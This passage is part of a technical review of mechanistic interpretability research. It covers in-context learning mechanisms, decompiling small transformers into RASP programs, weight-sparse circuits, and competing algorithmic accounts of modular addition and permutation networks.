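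*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study as evidence against such accounts. In that study, transformers trained on in-context least squares failed when the distribution of prompts changed. Exact least squares would not fail this way, because it works at any input scale. But gradient descent with a learning rate fixed in the weights would, as the slope of 9 illustrates, so such a failure doesn't settle whether a model has learned a procedure or memorised its training data.

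### Where the toy proofs stop applying

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that such results show that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent, but not that a language model's weights do so after training on ordinary text. The toy results also rest on assumptions that language models don't meet.

Linear attention is the most obvious simplification. In the worked example, a softmax over the scores 3 and 6 puts 95% of the weight on the second example and outputs 3.9. No average of 2 and 4 can exceed 4, so a softmax head can't reach 6 unless its output matrix scales up every answer. In 2022 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax layer to match one gradient step. The layer swaps in the 2023 study suggest that training can push softmax layers into a nearly linear range, but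 those models read vectors from simulated systems, and models trained on text may not do the same.

Another assumption is that prompts look like regression data. Von Oswald and colleagues' original weights divide by the number of examples, so they fit only prompts of one length and are undefined for a prompt without examples. At the size of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, these weights would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero. Shen and colleagues found that far fewer are close to zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

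The toy models also trained on a single family of tasks, so they only had to infer a weight vector or a matrix from a prompt. A language model's training data mixes translation, arithmetic and film reviews. If the model has already learned to translate, translation examples in the prompt may only need to identify the task.

Shen and colleagues tested the equivalence on LLaMA-7B. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. They gave the model eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders. Its predictions varied considerably more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that depend on order. This is good evidence against an exact equivalence but weaker evidence against an approximate one. A causal mask prevents early examples from attending to later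 ones, so a stack of layers taking gradient steps under such a mask would generally be sensitive to order too.

They also compared the model's ten most likely next tokens after reading the examples with its ten most likely after fine-tuning on them. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data to reach accuracy comparable to that of the model with a few examples in its prompt. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and that comparable level, 69%, with 512.

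But fine-tuning the whole model differs from the procedure in the toy proofs, where attention updates a small implicit model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this procedure by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a gap between in-context learning and gradient descent. They could not search all the possible sub-models, and they describe the equivalence of the two as an open hypothesis. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves similarly to both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on the same examples, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that a model runs either procedure.

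### Function vectors

Research on function vectors starts from components found in language models rather than from a textbook procedure. A function vector is an activation that represents the task a prompt demonstrates. Inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms after a prompt that contains none, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) recounts.

Yin and Steinhardt identified the heads responsible with a form of activation patching. For each task $t$, they averaged a head's output over many normal prompts, giving $\bar{a}^{\,t}$. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced the head's output with the average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

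$$\text{score}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads. In most of the 12 models studied, inserting this vector while the model read a shuffled prompt recovered most of the accuracy it had with intact examples.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. But a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing heads in order of induction score soon removes function-vector heads as well. Yin and Steinhardt's main comparison therefore left the strongest function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads. Without that control, removing induction heads seemed to hurt few-shot accuracy substantially. In their smallest model,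 with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which may be one reason why earlier work on small models favoured induction heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports that removing function-vector heads starts to harm predictions early in the text, and the harm then levels off. Removing induction heads does more harm the further into the text a token is. A measure that subtracts late errors from early ones therefore mostly cancels out the function-vector heads' contribution, which helps explain why the choice of measure matters so much. Models that gain layers during training, or that reuse the same layers in a loop, rely more on induction heads than a standard model does.

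In training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt think the copying rule is a stepping stone to function-vector heads. They also consider the possibility that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, but think this fits the evidence less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy badly.

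These experiments locate a signal that represents the task, but they don't explain how a head derives "antonym" from ten word pairs, or how later layers use the vector to turn "hot" into "cold". *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* also divides the heads into writers and cancellers. Removing writers has the opposite effect on the model's answers from removing cancellers, and this pattern holds for two families of rules in three models, so an experiment that removes both kinds at once measures only their net effect.

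### One network, several strategies

The regression studies drew a new problem for every training example. If training repeats a limited set of problems, a model can memorise them. A model trained only on lines with slopes 2 and 5 could recognise the slope in the worked example and answer 6 without any gradient step. Given (1, 3) and (2, 6), it would still answer close to 6 instead of the correct 9.

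*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor uses only problems from training, weighted by how well they fit the prompt, while the generalising predictor covers every problem that the source of those problems could produce. In linear regression, the generalising predictor is ridge regression. As the number of distinct training problems grew, the transformers shifted from resembling the memorising predictor to resembling the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they generalised at first and shifted to memorising with further training.

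A formula with three fitted parameters, which balances each predictor's error against its complexity, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula does not use the transformers' weights, so it can predict when a strategy will dominate but cannot show how attention carries it out.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits for such strategies in two-layer transformers. The sequences came from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A generalising network used a version of the induction rule that averages over the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state.

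A memorising network's first layer also attends to the previous state, but its second attention layer averages information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence instead of matching. This produces a single vector that identifies the chain. The last MLP layer combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the memorised probabilities. Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain, much as a language model produces antonyms when someone inserts the antonym vector.

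With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them. With more, they learned the induction rule, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains they would switch to memorising if training continued long enough. At the threshold of 94, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same set of chains, and some formed an induction head quickly while others never did. They attribute this to a race between the induction and memorisation circuits. Slowing down learning in the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by including each chain's identity in the input raised it tenfold.

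The strategies can share parts as well as compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt has two labelled characters and a third to label, which always belongs to the same class as one of the other two. A network can therefore copy the matching character's label or memorise which label goes with which class. To see which strategy the networks used, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the networks mostly gave the swapped label, and by the end they gave the memorised one.

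However, the final strategy was a hybrid, because it worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The second-layer heads attended to that label and copied it, whichever character it was attached to. The same heads had served as induction heads earlier in training, but the first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, these behaved almost exactly as before, including the ones that still learned from the prompt.

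## Recovering whole programs from small trained transformers

The studies of in-context learning identified a strategy, or the heads responsible for it, on one kind of prompt. A whole program has to account for everything a model outputs, on inputs of any length. Researchers have obtained such programs from small transformers by translating an ordinary trained model into code and deleting the parts that don't affect its output. They have also restricted training so that the finished model is easier to read.

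Early attempts started from models whose programs were already known. Tracr compiles RASP code into weights, and Baker (2023), Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) and Langosco and colleagues (2024) all tried to recover the code from those weights. Compiled models are an easy target, however. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work instead with models trained in the standard way.

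### Translating a model exactly

Their target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps RASP's `select`, `aggregate` and element-wise operations but uses softmax attention with real-valued scores, as an ordinary head does. A program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token at each position and the position itself. Both are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into logits.

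Layer normalisation is the first obstacle, because it divides by a number that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues replace the division in each layer normalisation with multiplication by a constant, and train the constants to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original. The normalisation is then linear, and they can fold it into the neighbouring weights. This works only if the change preserves the model's behaviour.

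Next, they give every path through the model its own variable. Write $t_i$ and $r_i$ for the one-hot token and position vectors at position $i$, and $E$ and $P$ for the matrices that embed them. The residual stream entering the first layer is $E t_i + P r_i$, so a first-layer head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ splits into four terms:

$$t_i^\top (E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P)\, r_j + r_i^\top (P^\top W_Q^\top W_K E)\, t_j + r_i^\top (P^\top W_Q^\top W_K P)\, r_j$$

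Each term becomes one `select` line, and the matrix in brackets is a table that a person can inspect. The first table scores tokens against tokens, and the last scores positions against positions. The head's output also splits into an average of the tokens it attends to and an average of their positions. The tables do not depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, nor does their size depend on the model's width. MLP outputs, however, stay in the model's own coordinates until a later step. Elhage and colleagues had expanded one-layer models without MLPs into similar tables. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to models with MLPs and any number of layers, and prove that the program computes exactly what the model does once the normalisation is linear.

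The program grows exponentially with depth because every head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, the two starting variables become 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 after the first attention layer. An MLP operation on each variable then adds 10 more, for a total of 20. Each later layer multiplies the number by ten, so there are 200 variables after two layers and 2,000 after three. A head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it can compare, which comes to 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines for the fourth layer's heads alone. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads. For GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads, the same calculation gives more than $10^{219}$ variables.

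### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues prune the program in stages, without ever writing it out in full. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which corresponds to many lines of code. They then expand the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally they prune individual pairs of query and key variables.

At each stage, every connection has a trainable gate. Closing a gate replaces what passes through the connection with a learned constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training balances leaving few gates open against keeping the pruned model's predictions close to the original model's. Varying this balance produces a range of programs, and the researchers pick the shortest that matches the original model on at least 90% of inputs.

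An input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree at every position scored in training, so a single mismatched number in a sorted list is a failure. The program must reproduce the model's own output, including its mistakes.

The last step replaces learned operations with simple primitives from a library, such as "attend to the previous position", "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive fits a matrix, the researchers push its entries towards zero and whole numbers, then interpret the resulting table themselves. In the published programs, primitives replace only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations, so a short program can still contain large tables that someone has to interpret. Primitives can also reduce accuracy. One program, for a task that interleaves three majority votes, matched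 its model on 92% of inputs before this step and 80% after it.

### What the programs do

The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations for finding the most frequent character in a text both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. Each program averages all the tokens with equal weight, uses each character's share of the text as its logit, and applies a softmax. For copying a list of distinct tokens, the method recovered the induction rule without being set up to look for it. The sorting model outputs one number at a time, and its single head attends mostly to the smallest number larger than the current one.

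The bracket-counting program is a good example of how attention and an MLP layer divide the work. The model reads strings of opening brackets, written "a", and closing brackets, written "b", that are correctly nested to a depth of at most four. At each position it has to mark every symbol that could legally come next, including the end of the string. Its program has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
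new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty selector in the first line gives equal attention to everything so far, including the start marker, so `a1` holds the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets. The second line is the MLP layer, which compares these shares. The third line passes the results to the logits unchanged. The sigmoid then converts each logit to a separate number between 0 and 1, because several symbols may be legal at once.

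An average alone does not give the depth, because it loses the length of the text. But every text has exactly one start marker, whose share is one divided by the length. Subtracting the share of "b" from the share of "a" and dividing by the share of the start marker gives the current depth. The MLP layer doesn't need to divide, since it can compare the difference with multiples of the start marker's share:

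| Text after the start marker | Start share | "a" share | "b" share | Depth | Legal next symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a b | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| a a b b | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | a, end |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |

An opening bracket is legal while the difference is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket is legal when the difference is positive, and the string can end when the difference is zero. This rule works at any length if the MLP layer can distinguish the shares. In a text of 150 tokens, one level of depth changes the difference by less than 0.007.

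The program would not work as a general bracket checker. After the illegal string "b a", the two shares are equal, so the rule would allow the string to end. The model never had to detect such mistakes because all its training strings were correctly nested. The programs for maximum depths of two and twelve use the same idea, but their heads give opening and closing brackets different weights, which makes the comparisons more complicated.

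### Length generalisation and recoverability

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. This conjecture is about tasks and leaves open whether the trained models contain those programs. Huang and colleagues tested the conjecture by training models with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and evaluating them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they tried many model sizes and settings and kept at least the model that generalised best.

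At least one model generalised to longer inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method recovered a program for each of the eight. No model generalised on the other three (parity, binary addition and copying text with repeated tokens), and the method failed on all of them. The researchers also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings with an even number of "a"s. Models generalised on 14 of these, and the method recovered programs for nine of them. It recovered none for the three languages on which models did not generalise.

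Whether a program can be recovered depends on the model as well as the task. On the task of copying distinct tokens, decompilation succeeded for a two-layer model that was 99% accurate at the longest lengths. It failed for a four-layer model that was perfect at training lengths but always wrong at the longest ones. It also failed for an earlier checkpoint of the two-layer model, which was 99.9% accurate at training lengths but only 81% accurate at the longest.

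Models that generalise can't always be decompiled, though, and some that don't generalise can be. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On the task of copying text in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, two could be decompiled although none of the ten passed 90% accuracy at the longest lengths.

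### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues attribute most failures to the model itself. If it relies on a tangle of heuristics, it contains no short program to find. Some of their evidence supports this. When they restored the original layer normalisation and pruned the failed models again, most still needed many of their connections. Theory also predicts the failure on one language, which requires the model to remember a symbol from arbitrarily far back. C-RASP, a dialect that theorists use to study length generalisation, cannot express that language.

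Other failures are harder to explain this way. Five formal-language models generalised but did not decompile, and in all five the obstacle was the linear replacement for layer normalisation. One of them had learned bracket strings with a maximum depth of three, and it was correct on every string tested, at every length. The program above solves its task if "four" is changed to "three". The model may have learned something messier, or it may use the division in layer normalisation as a step in a short algorithm, and the experiment does not show which. The method would miss such an algorithm because it replaces that division with multiplication by a constant.

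Whether a program can be recovered also depends on the inputs it must match. Six models were nearly perfect at training lengths and poor beyond them. When the researchers required programs to match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six decompiled. These three evidently had compact rules for the lengths they were trained on, and failed the original test because of their behaviour on longer inputs. The other three still matched on almost no inputs once their normalisation was made linear.

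Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program, but think this is uncommon. Measuring how often it happens would require models with known programs and realistic weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to make such models by converting compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. If a decompiler failed to recover the program from one of these models, the failure would clearly be due to the decompiler, since the model is known to implement a program.

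Even the successes come from models with at most four layers and a stream 256 numbers wide, each trained on a single task with a small vocabulary. These models also use absolute position embeddings, with one learned vector per position, whereas most current language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to be able to express a whole language model, because its training data is so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but leave testing this to future work.

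### Training a transformer to be a program

Researchers can build readability into the training, since an ordinary model may not contain a simple program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict the architecture so that every possible outcome of training corresponds to a readable program. Each variable has its own section of the residual stream, and each module writes its output to a new section. In the basic design, a head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. It maps each value of the query variable to a single value of the key variable and attends to the closest token with that key value. MLP layers act as lookup tables with a fixed number of inputs, usually two.

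Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a discrete choice such as which variable a head reads. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability for every option and sample from these probabilities. The samples get closer to all-or-nothing choices as training goes on. After training, they keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the model into a Python program that behaves identically, which they can examine with an ordinary debugger.

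This procedure learned the induction rule on a toy in-context learning task, with perfect test accuracy. It was also tested on seven of Weiss and colleagues' RASP tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five tasks and reached 98% on a sixth and 76% on the seventh, which was to list tokens in order of frequency. A program for labelling names of people, places and organisations in sentences of up to 32 words scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while a standard transformer scored 70.5. The code shows that a preceding "at" or "in" makes the program more likely to label a word as a place.

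But the programs got worse quickly with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. In the hardest setting, their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below that of standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame optimisation, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program under the same restrictions, but training failed to find it. The programs that training did find can also be hard to understand as a whole. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, an attention head checks for a 1 when the program fills early positions and for a 4 when it fills later ones. Finding the number makes the program more likely to output it there. Each line is clear, but much of the program consists of such heuristics.

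### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), letting the model learn its own variables but limiting its connections. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream). Spreading a concept over many channels would use up connections, so training discourages it.

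The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still reached a target loss, holding all other nodes at their average activations. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with ordinary weights). Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

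The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the type of mark to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

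Another of these circuits determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. Like the bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered, it has a head that averages over the text, in this case a signal for opening brackets. A later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. But the circuit has no equivalent of the start marker's share to correct for length. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should close a long nested list with one bracket when it needs two. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this error. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Correctly predicting new mistakes is better evidence for the explanation than reproducing the answers used to find it.

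Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, which OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents as a possible way to build models that are both capable and interpretable. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and do not expect sparse models to become as capable as leading models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls having to train special models a downside, but one they accept because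 the resulting circuits are so clean.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The findings would be more useful if dense models used the same mechanisms. The bracket circuit provides some evidence that they do, because dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues looked for a closer connection by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, show that the two models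 represent some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way.

It is also uncertain how well the circuits describe the sparse models themselves. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that their circuits fail some stricter tests.

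Dense weights may be unreadable even if the underlying mechanism is simple. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that features have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, which creates connections between unrelated features. Some of these "interference weights" are large enough to look important, even though they link features that never occur together. If researchers could identify and remove them, they might recover a sparse model from a dense one without training a new model.

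Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, compared sparse and dense models one weight at a time. They set an MLP weight to zero, collected the places in a text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

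About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a short rule that reliably passed the test. In two small models trained on stories, the share was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, it was 0.4%. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short rule that passed. A rule for when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight contributes to the computation.

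## One behaviour, several possible algorithms

Huang and colleagues accepted a decompiled program if its outputs matched the model's often enough, but other programs could pass the same test. Some of these would be the same computation written differently, and others would be different algorithms. Researchers studying the same network have repeatedly disagreed about which kind they had found.

### Different weights, identical outputs

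The query and key weights of a single head already have many equivalent versions. Take any invertible matrix $M$ whose size matches the keys, and replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose. Every score stays the same:

$$(M W_Q x_i)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K x_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

GPT-3's keys each have 128 numbers, so $M$ has 16,384 entries to choose. A single coordinate of a query therefore has no meaning on its own, which is one reason to study the QK circuit as a product.

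Rotary position encoding, which the Llama models and many others use, leaves much less freedom. It rotates successive pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. $M$ now cancels only if it commutes with the rotation for every distance. Since each pair rotates at its own speed, $M$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, so a head with 64 pairs has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The drawback is that the head has a different QK product, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, for each distance instead of a single one.

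Without rotary encoding, the merged product of a single head is unique. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that an outsider can recover it exactly from the head's outputs. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the merged QK weight is $W$, and the head multiplies whatever it attends to by $v$. If the input is the single token 1, all the attention goes to that token, so an output of 2 means that $v = 2$. For the sequence 2, 1, the two scores differ by $W$. If the output is 3.46, the head put 73% of its attention on the first token, which requires a score difference of 1, so $W = 1$. For inputs $d$ numbers wide, the procedure takes on the order of $d^2$ queries.

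The proof does not extend to several heads. If two heads have the same attention pattern on every input, the layer's function depends only on the sum of their outputs, so dividing that sum differently between them leaves the function unchanged. This counterexample requires identical patterns, so it doesn't show how ambiguous a typical trained layer is.

### The clock and the pizza

None of these changes affects the algorithm, but training can also produce networks that seem to reach the same answers by different steps. The best-studied case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1.

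In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number $a$ sits at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the number at which addition wraps around, and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. They concluded that the network adds the two numbers' angles. For example, on a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

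Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, because $\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on other tokens. To find out what models learn when attention can't do this, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant. They concluded that the models with constant attention use a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

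The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 on the dial lies close to the centre, in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. In general the midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which thin slice around that line contains it. An MLP layer can double the angle using absolute values instead of multiplying inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

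The midpoint method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Trained networks compensate with several circles that have different spacings, so numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the next. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a constant-attention network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

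This weakness also makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. The logit of the right answer depends on $a - b$ in the pizza algorithm, where it shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, but not in the clock algorithm. A second test uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input's embedding would change a logit. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both inputs must have the same gradient.

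| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the inputs | adds their angles | averages their positions |
| Nonlinear step | multiplication | absolute value |
| Logit for answer $c$ | $\cos w(a+b-c)$ | $\lvert\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\rvert \cos w(a+b-c)$ |
| Network that Zhong and colleagues assigned to it | ordinary attention | constant attention |
| Gradient similarity in that network | 33% | 99% |
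| Distance irrelevance in that network (low if the logit depends on $a - b$) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

When one circle was isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention grew, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

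Most of their networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was about 6% to 12% in networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

### Are they one algorithm?

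Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are the same, but in different senses. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a template that both would fit. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

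A prime such as 59 cannot be split up like this, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to answers that are close together on one circle. Because every circle puts the numbers in a different order, only the right answer is favoured on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and find roughly that growth in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They accept that two networks may implement the template with quite different low-level steps.

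Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that training does not produce the clock at all. Their argument starts from the form of a first-layer neuron, which in these networks is close to $\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$ before the nonlinear step. If $\phi = \psi$, this equals

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

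and so depends on the inputs only through the sum of their two points on the circle. That is the pizza. In networks with attention the two phases almost always agreed. The researchers also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks and found that its neurons form the same filled disc as the pizza network's, where a clock would give an empty ring. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, without attention, learned unrelated phases and a doughnut-shaped representation, of which the disc is a projection.

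The neuron measurements are strong evidence that the two kinds of network are much more alike than you'd expect from their names. *Assign and Add* (2026) adds a little support, finding that one neuron's input nearly perfectly matches the theoretical form in a small model trained on a related task. But the gradients and logits that Zhong and colleagues measured differ between their two example networks. The networks run the same algorithm if "algorithm" means combining rough clues from several circles, but possibly different ones if it includes how each clue is computed.

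### Rival accounts of permutation networks

The competing groups in modular addition began with different networks, but two groups studying permutations came to incompatible conclusions about the same architecture trained on the same task. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention. They learn to combine two reorderings of five items into the single reordering, out of 120 possible ones, that has the same effect.

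Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one permutation after the other. For each candidate answer $c$, the network would then multiply the product of the two input matrices by the matrix of $c$'s inverse and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest when the result is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is right. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$.

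Mathematicians know all the basic families of such matrices for five items, and Chughtai and colleagues found signs of only two in their main network. The patterns predicted by these two families explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with that approximation reduced the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying by 1 or −1. In their account, the neurons compare positions. Imagine shuffling five cards twice and asking whether the card that starts in place 1 ends in place 5. The answer is yes if the first shuffle moves it to, say, place 3 and the second moves the card in place 3 to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

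| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first shuffle, if it sends the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From the second shuffle, if it takes a card from here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

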